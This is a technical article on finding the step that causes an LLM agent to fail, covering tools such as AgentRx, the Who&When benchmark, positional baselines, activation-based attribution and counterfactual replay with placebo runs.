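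The second tool reads the reports of nine automatic validators instead of the log, and groups the problems by severity and type. In one case, it attributed the failure to an input field named "applications" that the prompt required to be named "available_apps". Grouping is necessary because the validators can flag more than 80% of the model calls in a complex run. Many of those problems are harmless because models often correct small deviations themselves, so the most frequent warning in a run may not indicate why it failed.

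Both tools look for faults in what the agents did. Mulian and colleagues also tried giving the diagnosing model a successful run of the same task for comparison. They used 24 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark where agents operate simulated apps, with GPT-4o, Mistral Medium and Llama 4 as the agents' models. On 13 tasks at least one model succeeded and at least one failed, which gave 26 pairs of runs. GPT-4o diagnosed each failure twice, once from the failed run alone and once from the pair.

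The researchers judged the diagnosis from the pair to be better in 12 cases and about as good in the other 14. One task was to find how many days remained on a Spotify subscription. GPT-4o's diagnosis from the failed run alone was that the final agent "did not provide a valid final answer", which is the symptom. Its diagnosis from the pair identified the actual error, which was that another agent had rounded the number of days incorrectly. In a second task, the diagnosis from the failed run alone was that an agent had produced no output, whereas the comparison showed that the system had looked for product reviews when the user wanted replies to a question.

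This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the 26 pairs come from only 13 tasks and the researchers judged their tool's output themselves. The result is still plausible, because a successful run works like a reference solution. If another run of the refund task had opened the March 2026 policy and paid $150, a model would be very unlikely to miss the difference.

Comparing the failed run with a successful one could also turn up differences that don't matter. Two runs may differ in their wording, the order of their steps and the tools they use, especially if different models produced them. The best comparison is therefore with a successful run by the same model in the same scaffold. Transluce's sample instructions for Docent include a useful check of whether avoiding the suspected failure was material to the successful run. If the same mistake appears in the successful run, it can't be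 the whole explanation for the failure.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the analyst to look for a "moment of wrong commitment", where the agent commits to a flawed approach. The agent might start an expensive full-scale run without a small trial, or change correct code to match a faulty reference. For tasks that no run has passed, the prompt suggests running small experiments in the workspace instead. Such tasks are common on hard benchmarks. In the hardest part of *Agents' Last Exam*, most agents passed no tasks.

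Mulian and colleagues also used their findings to revise the prompts of IBM's agent system, then tested it on 204 tasks involving the GitLab website. The share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts rose from 47% to 52% with GPT-4o, from 38% to 46% with Llama 4 and from 35% to 42% with Mistral Medium. The revisions covered many problems at once, so the gains don't show whether any single diagnosis was correct. A careful engineer might also have achieved some of the gains without the tools.

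### Turning rules into checks

AgentRx turns the rules of a task into small checks and runs them on the log. It then gives the list of violations to the model that diagnoses the failure.

The system first converts the log into a standard format. A language model then writes two kinds of constraint. Global constraints come from the tool specifications and any written policy. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* gives the example of a rule against deleting data without the user's confirmation. Dynamic constraints come from the task instruction and the log up to the current step, so they can refer to what a tool returned earlier in the run.

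Each constraint $C$ consists of a guard, which determines whether it applies to step $k$, and an assertion, which is the test itself:

$$\text{EVAL}_C(k)=\begin{cases}(\text{skip},\varnothing) & \text{if } g_{C,k}=0\\ (\phi_{C,k},\,e) & \text{if } g_{C,k}=1\end{cases}$$

Here $g_{C,k}$ is the value of the guard, $\phi_{C,k}$ is either "satisfied" or "violated", and $e$ is the evidence. The guard stops AgentRx from testing a refund rule on a step that looks up an address. AgentRx records each violation in a validation log, with its step number and evidence.

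In one run, an agent for an online shop told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a short program that extracts the number from the agent's message and compares it with the number of variants marked as available in the tool's output. The two did not match. The program can also raise false alarms, because if it finds no number directly before the word "available", it takes the first whole number in the message, which could be a price.

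A language model tests the rules that are hard to express in code, such as whether the customer explicitly agreed before the agent cancelled an order. It must discard any criterion with missing or ambiguous evidence. This stops it from reporting violations based on gaps in the log, but a violation that falls in a gap counts as a pass.

A final model, the judge, reads the run and the validation log. It can also receive a checklist of yes/no questions for nine categories of failure. It starts at the first failure, checks later steps for signs that the agent recovered, and moves on to the next failure if it finds them. The judge may overrule reported violations, because a real violation isn't always the cause of the failure. In the refund run, a check on the amount paid would correctly report a violation at step 11. The cause would be at step 4, where a check on whether the agent had opened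 the newest policy would also correctly report a violation.

Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx with GPT-5 on their 170 annotated runs. The table compares the judge alone with the judge given the checklist and the violations of constraints that AgentRx generated step by step.

| Source of the runs | Correct step, judge alone | Correct step, with AgentRx | Correct category, judge alone | Correct category, with AgentRx |
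|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (shop service) | 29.9% | 39.3% | 30.8% | 47.0% |
| Flash (cloud incidents) | 80.2% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 59.5% |
| Magentic-One (web and files) | 32.6% | 35.6% | 35.6% | 42.4% |
| Mixed runs from two earlier datasets | 51.9% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 59.3% |

The gains are substantial on τ-bench and the mixed runs, and small or absent elsewhere. On Flash, where half the runs have three steps or fewer, the judge needed little help to find the correct step. The paper highlights the best variant for each dataset, which makes the results look somewhat better. For example, its 82.5% accuracy at finding the correct step on Flash comes from the variant with the checklist but no violations.

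The paper reports a 75% average relative improvement in finding the correct step over an adapted version of the Who&When method. On τ-bench, that method found the correct step in only 18.8% of runs, far fewer than GPT-5 did with a plain prompt. Microsoft's announcement reports a gain of 23.6 percentage points, from an earlier version of the benchmark with 115 runs.

The checks also did not help the judge recognise when the user had supplied too little information. This was the most common cause of failure on τ-bench, accounting for a third of the runs. The judge with the checklist never identified it correctly, with or without the violations. This makes sense, since rules about tools and policies mostly concern what the agent does rather than what the user leaves out.

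A real violation can also lead the judge to blame a symptom instead of the cause. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had been downloaded and based its plan on that assumption. AgentRx focused on a content-policy block at step 51 and gave that as the failure type. This is the same mistake as blaming step 11 for the wrong refund, but the accompanying validation log makes it look more rigorous.

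The judge alone cost $0.05 per run. A cheaper version of AgentRx, which generates all constraints at once from the full log, cost $0.18. It did slightly better than the step-by-step version at finding the correct step on τ-bench and Magentic-One, but on the mixed runs it scored 50.4%, no better than the judge alone. AgentRx is therefore most attractive where an agent works under explicit rules, as in the shop. For open-ended tasks, it makes sense to try the judge alone first.

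### Testing a postmortem

Whatever method produced it, a postmortem should pass four checks before anyone acts on it or includes it in a count.

| Check | How to do it | Blaming step 11 | Blaming step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the references exist? | A program looks for the quoted words at the cited step. | Pass | Pass |
| Do they support the claims? | A person or a second model reads each claim beside the cited passage. | Pass for the wrong refund, fail for "careless" | Pass |
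| Does the cause come before the symptom? | Compare the step numbers. | Fail: both are step 11 | Pass: step 4 precedes step 11 |
| Does it consider a rival cause? | Look for a named rival and the evidence against it. | Fail | Pass |

The poor postmortem does quite well on the first two checks, so verifying citations isn't enough. The second check works best if the reader can't see the rest of the postmortem, because a coherent story can make a weak reference look convincing. A postmortem can easily pass the fourth check with an implausible rival cause, so the reader should ask which other step looks most suspicious and whether the postmortem addresses it. If the log can't rule out a serious rival, the postmortem should list both causes. The analyst can then restart the run from the suspected step, with that step corrected, and see whether it succeeds.

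## Finding the step that caused the failure

A useful postmortem depends on identifying the right step, so researchers have measured how often language models do this. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the usual formulation of failure attribution. They defined the decisive step, tested three ways of prompting a model to find it, and released Who&When, the benchmark used for several of the results above.

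### What makes a step decisive

In their notation, $Z(\tau)=1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and $Z(\tau)=0$ if it succeeds. Suppose agent $i$ makes a mistake at step $t$. Replacing that action with a correct one, keeping every earlier step and adjusting the later steps so that they follow correctly, gives a new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if this change turns failure into success. The indicator $\Delta$ is then 1, and for any other mistake it is 0:

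$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=Z(\tau)\,\bigl(1-Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\bigr)$$

Several mistakes in one run can pass this test, so the definition selects the earliest:

$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t):\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t$$

In the refund run, the customer would have received $150 if the agent had opened the March 2026 policy at step 4, calculated the right amount at step 9, or paid the right amount at step 11. All three mistakes are decisive, but under the definition, step 4 counts as the cause of the failure.

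The annotators of Who&When read the logs and judged what would have happened, rather than running the experiment that the definition describes. Their guidelines also differ from the formula. Annotators first chose the one agent most directly responsible for the failure, then chose a step by that agent. If several agents had made mistakes, they chose the agent whose mistake was most serious. Suppose a search agent makes a small mistake early on and a coding agent makes a serious one later, and correcting either would make the run succeed. The formula selects the search agent's mistake, but an annotator following the guidelines would choose the coding agent. Annotators also had to name an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake.

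Three experts divided the logs among themselves and flagged the labels they were unsure of (15% to 30%, depending on the expert). They discussed the flagged labels until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log.

The logs fall into two very different groups. For each of the 126 algorithm-generated logs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of agents to answer a single question. These logs have only five to ten steps. The other 58, the hand-crafted logs, come from Magentic-One and have up to 130 steps.

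### Three ways to search a log

The three protocols differ in how much of the log the model sees at once, and therefore in how many calls they need. The last column assumes 500 tokens per step and leaves out the instructions.

| Protocol | Procedure | Model calls for $n$ steps | A log of 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. | 1 | 1 call, 32,000 tokens |
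| Step by step | The model reads the log up to step 1, then up to step 2, and so on. It stops at the first step it considers a mistake. | Up to $n$ | Up to 64 calls, 1.04 million tokens |
| Binary search | The model decides which half contains the mistake, then divides that half again until one step remains. | $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ | 6 calls, 63,000 tokens |

Step-by-step reading is expensive because each call repeats everything before it, although caching would reduce the cost. False alarms can also stop the search too early. If the model wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, it has a 38% chance ($0.95^{19}$) of reaching a mistake at step 20. The prompt includes an instruction not to be overly critical, presumably for this reason. The model also has to judge each step without seeing its consequences, so it can easily miss a mistake that looks reasonable, such as opening the 2024 policy.

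Binary search cannot recover once the model picks the wrong half of the log. A model that picks the correct half 90% of the time will get all six decisions right in only 53% of 64-step logs. Discarding half the log can also remove the later evidence that an earlier step was a mistake.

### The 2025 starting point

Zhang and colleagues ran the protocols with GPT-4o, with and without giving it the correct answer to the question. The table gives the averages of the two.

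| Protocol | Correct agent, algorithm-generated | Correct agent, hand-crafted | Correct step, algorithm-generated | Correct step, hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |

In the paper's abstract, "the best method" has 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% in identifying the step. But these figures are overall averages from two different protocols. The model read the log all at once for the first and step by step for the second.

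Reading the whole log helps a model compare the agents but makes the exact step harder to find. A combined method used each protocol for the task it did best. On the hand-crafted logs, GPT-4o read everything to name the agent responsible, then checked only that agent's steps, one at a time. This raised step accuracy to 12.3% but used 149,000 tokens per log, compared with 17,000 for a single reading.

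The abstract also reports that some methods did worse than random guessing. For the algorithm-generated logs, whether this is true depends on how accurate random guessing is. Zhang and colleagues give 19.1%, which seems too high for logs of five to ten steps. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) calculate 12.0% from the lengths of the logs, which would put the all-at-once protocol roughly at chance.

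Giving the model the correct answer raised the accuracy of step-by-step reading from 15.3% to 25.5% on the algorithm-generated logs. Zhang and colleagues write that the answer helped in all cases, but in their results accuracy fell slightly in two cases, including from 8.8% to 7.0% for step-by-step reading of the hand-crafted logs.

An approximate location is easier to find than the exact step. On the hand-crafted logs, the all-at-once protocol picked a step within five steps of the labelled one 43% of the time. That helps a person who will read the surrounding passage, though a window of 11 steps covers much of a short log. All three protocols also correctly identified the web browser as the agent most often at fault across the 58 hand-crafted runs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a method could get the same answer by blaming whichever agent does the most work.

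### Newer models and a larger benchmark

In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated two of the protocols with recent models, on 182 of the Who&When logs and on a test set of 1,251 text-only runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. The newer benchmark contains about 12,000 failed runs and comes partly from the same researchers as the original. The figures are the percentage of logs in which the method named the labelled step.

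| Method | Who&When, algorithm-generated | Who&When, hand-crafted | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16.4 | 5.8 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all at once | 26.6 | 3.5 | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, all at once | 22.0 | 10.3 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all at once | 27.4 | 18.4 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, step by step | 32.3 | 17.2 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, step by step | 29.8 | 21.3 | 62.2 |
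| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0 | 19.0 | 63.6 |

The models have clearly improved since GPT-4o, but on the original benchmark they still miss the labelled step in at least two thirds of the logs. Scores on Who&When Pro are much higher, partly because its logs are shorter. A random guess is right a quarter of the time there, which implies that many logs have only a few candidate steps. Even so, reading one step at a time at least roughly doubles accuracy, while two of the three models do no better than guessing under the all-at-once protocol.

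Larger models do better still. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them by prompting them directly on Who&When. On algorithm-generated logs, GPT-5.6 Terra found the step that caused the failure 52.4% of the time and Claude Opus 5 found it 50.8% of the time. On hand-crafted logs, Claude Opus 4.8 did best at finding the step, at 39.3%. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the hand-crafted logs.

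The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 logs, so 39.3% would be 11 correct answers out of 28. The 95% confidence interval would then be about 24% to 58%, which is far too wide to rank the models. A cautious estimate is that the strongest models now find the labelled step in about half of short logs and perhaps a third of long ones.

### Why models blame symptoms

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) attributes many of the misses to what it calls downstream contamination. After a mistake, the agent works from a corrupted context, and its later steps often look worse than the mistake itself. In one Who&When run, the browsing agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and spent the following steps on failed attempts to recover. A method that scores each step separately will tend to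 pick one of those attempts instead of the wrong click.

Their method, SOAP, passes some of the blame backwards. An open-weight model reads the log, and SOAP gives each step a base score $S$ according to how far the model's internal representation of it departs from the patterns of ordinary steps. The model's attention weights then indicate how much each later step drew on each earlier one. The final score is

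$$\tilde S(s_i)=S(s_i)+\gamma B_i$$

where $B_i$ is the average base score of the later steps, weighted by how strongly they depend on step $i$, and $\gamma$ sets how much this evidence counts. Suppose that in the refund run the payment at step 11 has a base score of 1.4 and the policy lookup at step 4 only 1.0. The steps that depend on the lookup average 1.3, while step 12, the only one after the payment, scores 0.4. With $\gamma=0.8$, step 4 rises to 2.04 and step 11 to 1.72, so SOAP now blames the lookup.

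In tests on half of each set, SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B as the reading model found the step that caused the failure in 47.6% of algorithm-generated logs and 34.5% of hand-crafted ones. When asked directly, the same model found it in at most 17.5% and 16.1%, respectively. SOAP needs no labelled steps to build its reference patterns, but the researchers used labelled logs to choose its settings, including $\gamma$.

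### Hypotheses, repeated runs and training

**Iterated hypotheses.** RAFFLES, one of the strongest published methods on Who&When, has a judge model propose a decisive step and give its reasons. Separate evaluators criticise the proposal, for instance by pointing to an earlier step that was already at fault, and the judge tries again with all previous proposals and criticisms in view. On the refund run, the judge might first propose the payment at step 11. An evaluator could object that the agent had already calculated $120 at step 9. If the judge then proposed step 9, an evaluator could object that the calculation followed the 2024 policy, which leads back to step 4. The method works on a single log, but more rounds won't correct a mistake that neither the judge nor the evaluators can recognise.

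**Repeated runs.** FAMAS (2025) borrows an idea from software testing, where engineers compare which lines of code run in failing and passing tests. It repeats the task, groups equivalent actions together, and gives each action a suspiciousness score that is higher the more closely the action goes with failure. A standard score from software testing, known as Ochiai, shows the principle:

$$s=\frac{e_f}{\sqrt{(e_f+n_f)(e_f+e_p)}}$$

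Here $e_f$ and $n_f$ are the numbers of failed runs with and without the action, and $e_p$ is the number of successful runs with it. FAMAS extends this kind of score with factors for how active each agent and each action is within the runs. Suppose the refund agent attempts its task 20 times and fails in ten:

| Action | Failed runs with it | Successful runs with it | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
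| Open the 2024 policy | 8 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Issue a refund of any amount | 10 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Issue a refund of $120 | 8 | 0 | 0.89 |

The score correctly ranks the 2024 policy above refunds in general, because every run issues a refund. But if the method groups refunds by amount, the wrong payment ranks first, because it is even more closely associated with failure than the policy that caused it. The result therefore depends heavily on how the method groups actions. The comparison also needs both failed and successful runs, and the analyst has to be able to run the agent again, so the method can't be used on old logs.

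**Trained attributors.** AgenTracer uses reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion parameters to find the step that caused a failure. It creates labelled examples by corrupting a step in a successful run, so that the location of the fault is known, and by replaying failed runs with altered steps to find one whose correction makes the run succeed. Its developers have not released the model, so other researchers have to rely on the reported scores.

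Jin and colleagues' own method, ReCast, uses a model's internal activations rather than asking it for a written answer. Qwen3.5-27B reads the log, and ReCast records its activations at each step and measures how far they depart from the average in successful runs. A small network, trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs, then uses this data to rank the steps. It ranked the labelled step first in 45.4% of algorithm-generated logs and 33.3% of hand-crafted ones.

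On Who&When Pro, ReCast scored 91.4%, but only after training on other runs from the same benchmark. Two other trained methods scored much lower on the older Who&When benchmark than on Who&When Pro. ASCon scored 82.7% on Who&When Pro but 26.3% and 21.8% on the two parts of Who&When, and StepFinder scored 69.8% on the newer benchmark but 22.9% and 19.0% on the older one. Who&When Pro's shorter logs explain some of the gap. The rest probably comes from the methods learning how one benchmark produces and labels its failures, so the lower scores are the better guide for someone with logs from a new system.

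The same doubt applies to a result from Zheng and colleagues. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to identify the labelled step. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe found the step in 47.6% of algorithm-generated logs, while prompting the model found it in 14.3% at best. They conclude that the model's activations contain more information about the failure than its answers do. They may be right, but activations also carry information about position, so a probe trained on labels could learn where the labels usually fall.

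### How much a rule can score without reading

Position matters because labels are not spread evenly through the logs. Naagarajan and Streif tested rules that ignore the content of a log and always name the same position. Their best-known figure is that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time. It covers three sets of failures by Llama 3.1 agents on τ-bench:

| Failed runs | Number | Always the last step |
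|---|---|---|
| Airline, Llama 3.1 70B | 39 | 67% |
| Airline, Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 88% |
| Retail, Llama 3.1 8B | 110 | 96% |
| Airline, Gemma 2 27B | 27 | 41% |
| Airline, Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 15% |

The rule does so well on the Llama runs because of how the researchers labelled them. Most of these failures are omissions, in which the agent stops before the work is done. In a typical example, it looks up the customer's details and then hands the case to a human without changing the reservation. The researchers labelled an omission at the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at or close to the end. In 14 of the 34 airline failures with the 8B model, the agent took only one step, so every rule picked the right one.

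The other widely quoted figure, that replay could verify a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, comes from a different set of runs, all by Llama 3.1 8B. Naagarajan and Streif checked after each step whether the expected database changes could still produce the right result. A step counted as verified if it made that impossible. They found such a step in 56 of 154 airline failures but only 10 of 442 retail failures.

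This test is stricter than the definition in Who&When. If an agent hands over a case too early, it has done no permanent damage, so no step meets the test, even though replacing the handover with the missing work would make the run succeed. In the refund run, the stricter test would pick step 11 instead of step 4. The 66 cases therefore show that these agents seldom did irreversible damage, but the other 530 failures may still have had a step worth correcting.

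The share of failures with a verifiable step also depends on the agent and the task. With GPT-4.1 on a later version of the benchmark, Naagarajan and Streif could verify a step in 63% of retail failures and 87% of telecom failures. Their criticism of the labels still holds. When they scored only 38 failures with a verified step, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing.

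Their remedy is to report the lift, which is a method's accuracy minus that of the best positional rule:

$$L=\text{Acc}(f)-A_{\text{pos}}$$

The candidates are always the first, always the middle and always the last step. To avoid choosing the rule on the same data that judges it, they pick the best one on a random half of the runs, score it on the other half, and average over many such splits. They also calculate a confidence interval, since a small lift may be luck. A small invented example shows the subtraction:

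| Run | Steps | Labelled step | First | Middle | Last | Method under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | **5** | **5** |
| B | 7 | 7 | 1 | 4 | **7** | 3 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 1 | 5 | **9** | **9** |
| D | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | **2** |
| E | 11 | 6 | 1 | **6** | 11 | **6** |
| Correct | | | 0% | 20% | 60% | 80% |

The method is right in 80% of runs and the best rule in 60%, so the method's lift is only $0.8-0.6=0.2$. A method with 50% accuracy on a benchmark where the best rule gets 10% has a lift of 0.4, which is twice as high.

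Naagarajan and Streif applied the correction to published results on Who&When. On this benchmark, always naming the first step is correct for 15.9% of the algorithm-generated logs, and always naming the last step is correct for 12.1% of the hand-crafted ones. The published results include those for RAFFLES and AgenTracer, as well as CORRECT, which retrieves error patterns drawn from labelled runs, and CHIEF, which builds a causal graph of the log and works backwards through it. A method keeps its advantage after the correction if the confidence interval of its lift is entirely above zero.

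| Method | Logs | Accuracy | Lift in points | Keeps its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Algorithm-generated | 51.6% | +35.7 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, with the correct answer | Algorithm-generated | 42.9% | +27.0 | Yes |
| CORRECT | Algorithm-generated | 38.1% | +22.2 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, without the answer | Algorithm-generated | 37.3% | +21.4 | Yes |
| Best 2025 protocol | Algorithm-generated | 25.4% | +9.5 | No |
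| CHIEF | Hand-crafted | 29.3% | +17.2 | Yes |
| RAFFLES | Hand-crafted | 27.6% | +15.5 | Yes |
| AgenTracer | Hand-crafted | 20.7% | +8.6 | No |
| CORRECT | Hand-crafted | 17.2% | +5.1 | No |
| Best 2025 protocol | Hand-crafted | 8.6% | −3.4 | No |

Only RAFFLES keeps an advantage on both kinds of log. On the algorithm-generated logs, always naming the second step is harder to beat than any of the three positional rules. It is right 26.0% of the time, slightly more often than the best protocol of 2025. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT still score higher, though Naagarajan and Streif did not repeat their significance tests against this rule. GPT-5.6 Luna, at 32.0%, beats it by only about six points.

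Published accuracies are also specific to the underlying model and implementation. CHIEF's reported accuracy on hand-crafted logs is 29.3%, but Jin and colleagues measured 24.1% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. On half of the logs, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues measured 14.9% with GPT-4o and 3.5% with Qwen3.5-9B. Anyone adopting a method should test it with the model they intend to use.

A judge can score low partly because its prompt doesn't define the label. On the airline failures of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B matched the label in 41% of runs. This rose to 85% when Naagarajan and Streif added to its prompt that the decisive step of an omission is the point where the agent gives up. Always choosing the last step still did slightly better, at 88%, but the improvement shows that much of the judge's error came from a difference in definitions.

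By contrast, position is a poor guide to the error in TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark of structured traces. Each trace consists of spans, which are records of single operations with a name, a status and other attributes, and people have marked the spans that contain errors. In the 143 traces that Naagarajan and Streif used, the best positional rules were right 10% of the time on web research and 3% on software tasks. A GPT-4o judge came within two steps of the error chosen as the label in 18% of traces and never named it exactly. The judge did poorly partly because GPT-4o is an old model. Another reason is that 81% of the traces have more than one marked error, with an average of four, so a method can find a real error that isn't the label.

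### When experts name different steps

Tanjim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that there is often no single correct answer to which step caused a failure. For their benchmark, MP-Bench, three experienced AI engineers independently read 289 logs from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. The engineers marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, explained why, and wrote what the agent should have done instead.

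All three experts marked 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Many of these differences are defensible. For example, one expert may think an agent should have searched the web before writing code, while another accepts starting with code, so they blame different steps for the same failure.

The 56.1% includes disagreements over minor mistakes, because In and colleagues did not ask for one decisive step. Two experts could agree on the most important mistake and still add to the figure by differing over minor ones, so it does not mean that experts disagree about the decisive step in more than half of all failures. The experts who labelled Who&When did have to choose one step, but they discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, so the final labels don't show how often their initial answers differed.

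In and colleagues therefore score rankings instead of single answers. They rank each step by the share of experts who marked it, run the model three times on the same log, and rank its answers in the same way. The measure of agreement, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), gives most weight to the top of the ranking:

$$\text{nDCG}=\frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the ideal ranking}},\qquad \text{DCG}=\sum_{k}\frac{r_k}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

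In the simplest version, $r_k$ is the share of experts who marked the step that the model ranked $k$th. Suppose all three experts mark step 4 of the refund run, one also marks step 9, and another marks step 11. The ideal ranking has a DCG of $1+0.21+0.17=1.38$. A model that ranks step 9 first and step 4 second gets $0.33+0.63=0.96$, so its nDCG is 0.70, whereas exact matching would have given its first choice a score of zero.

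Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached an nDCG of 0.44 on the hand-crafted logs, where random answers got 0.13, and 0.79 on the automatically generated ones, where random answers got 0.31. This version of nDCG gives extra weight to steps on which the experts agree. Combining models from different companies helped. One run each of GPT-4.1, GPT-oss-120B and Sonnet 4.5 together reached 0.50 on the hand-crafted logs.

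In and colleagues conclude that single labels made models look incapable in earlier benchmarks. The results partly support this, because models often find steps that at least one expert also blames, and exact matching gives no credit for those. But nDCG is more generous, as the refund example shows, so a higher nDCG score doesn't prove that the models were better than Who&When suggested. A score of 0.44 on long logs is also low enough that the models could still be making many real mistakes.

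Accuracy against one label is still worth reporting, but it shouldn't be judged against 100%. Before judging a method on their own logs, analysts can have two people independently name the decisive step in each of a sample of logs. If the two agree on 60% of the logs, a method that matches one of them on 55% is doing nearly as well as the other person. Analysts can also accept either person's answer, but a random guess is then more likely to be right. On a log of eight steps, a random guess is right 12.5% of the time with one accepted step and 37.5% with three, so analysts need to recalculate the random and positional baselines under the same rule.

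## Testing a diagnosis by running the agent again

The claim that one step caused a failure is a prediction about what would have happened if that step had been different. Even a careful reading of the log can't confirm it. The annotators of Who&When had to imagine the alternative run, but an analyst who can still run the agent can test the prediction.

### Why a plain rerun is a poor test

Applying the fix and rerunning the task from the beginning doesn't reliably show whether the fix worked, because a language model's output varies from run to run. The second run may differ from the first at many steps that have nothing to do with the fix. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which describes a system that adjusts what an agent keeps in its context, gives this variation and the cost as reasons for not rerunning whole tasks.

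In *Repair or Resample*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often reruns alone repair failures. They collected 536 failed runs on web tasks from three multi-agent frameworks, all using DeepSeek V4 Flash, and reran each task up to three times without telling the system what had gone wrong. This repaired 6.90% of the failures. The rate was 4.29% when the system first reflected on its failed answer and 3.73% when it received comments from a separate critic, so generic feedback did not help.

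A pass after a fix may not be good evidence for the diagnosis, even though so few failures disappear by themselves. Successful runs were unstable too. Luan and colleagues reran 54 of them three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. A run can also pass with the fault still in place. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the agents never obtained the weather records. In a rerun, the system answered 30% but acknowledged relying on general historical patterns, and the grader accepted the answer.

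SymTrace, the tool that Luan and colleagues built, keeps the earlier steps fixed. It records every model response and tool result, then restarts the system and feeds it those records up to a chosen step, checking that each new request matches the recorded one. After that step the system runs live. The researchers used SymTrace with a detector that looks for a suspicious step and gives the system one repair instruction there. This repaired 20.15% of the failures in a single attempt, nearly three times as many as the full reruns repaired in up to three attempts. A single intervention at a random step repaired 3.73%, and one at the last step repaired 1.31%. Neither of these interventions used the detector's evidence about the fault, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right step and how much from giving a better instruction.

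### Replay with a placebo

Counterfactual replay means restoring a run to an earlier state, changing one step and letting the agent continue. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark released in October 2026, use it to score models that diagnose failures. The procedure also works for testing a single postmortem:

1. Choose the suspected step and one replacement action.
2. Restore the environment and the agent's context to their state just before that step.
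3. Execute the replacement and show the agent the result.
4. Let the same agent continue to the end by itself. Repeat this several times from the same restored state.
5. Do the same again with the agent's original action. This is the placebo.
6. Subtract the placebo's success rate from the replacement's.

The placebo is necessary because the agent gets a new chance at every later step and may recover without help. In ReplayRCA, replaying the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time. Without a placebo, a diagnosis that changed nothing would have appeared to cause those successes.

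Canale and Soulis call the difference causal repair. For a replacement action $a'$ at step $t$, where the agent originally took action $a_t$, it is

$$\hat\rho(t,a')=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}Y_j(t,a')-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}Y_j(t,a_t)$$

Here $k$ is the number of continuations on each side, five in ReplayRCA, and $Y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the agent succeeds four times out of five with the replacement and once out of five with the placebo, causal repair is $0.8-0.2=0.6$, or +60 points.

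A result of +60 from a single failure is less certain than it looks. Suppose the replacement makes no difference and five of the ten continuations succeed by luck. At least four of those successes will fall on the replacement's side about 10% of the time. With ten continuations per side and ten successes in total, at least eight will fall on the replacement's side about 1% of the time. Five continuations per side are enough for averages over many failures, but a team about to rebuild part of its agent because of one diagnosis should run more.

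One of ReplayRCA's failures shows how the score works. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and finished after 44 steps. The checker found that the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models each proposed one correction:

| Diagnosing model | Step | Replacement action | Successes | Placebo successes | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 and six others | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
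| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | 43 | Send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The placebo at step 42 succeeded three times, presumably because the agent then wrote a new email at step 43 and often got it right. A model that blamed step 42 and proposed a harmless change there could have appeared to repair the run. Gemini 3.8 Flash's change was harmful because it altered a correct refund.

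### What ReplayRCA found

The failures come from OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online shop. The agents handle late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock, and the tasks contain traps such as outdated policies, customers with the same name and order numbers that appear only in a photograph. Every tool is deterministic. Before each intervention, the software reruns all the earlier actions and checks that every result matches the original byte for byte.

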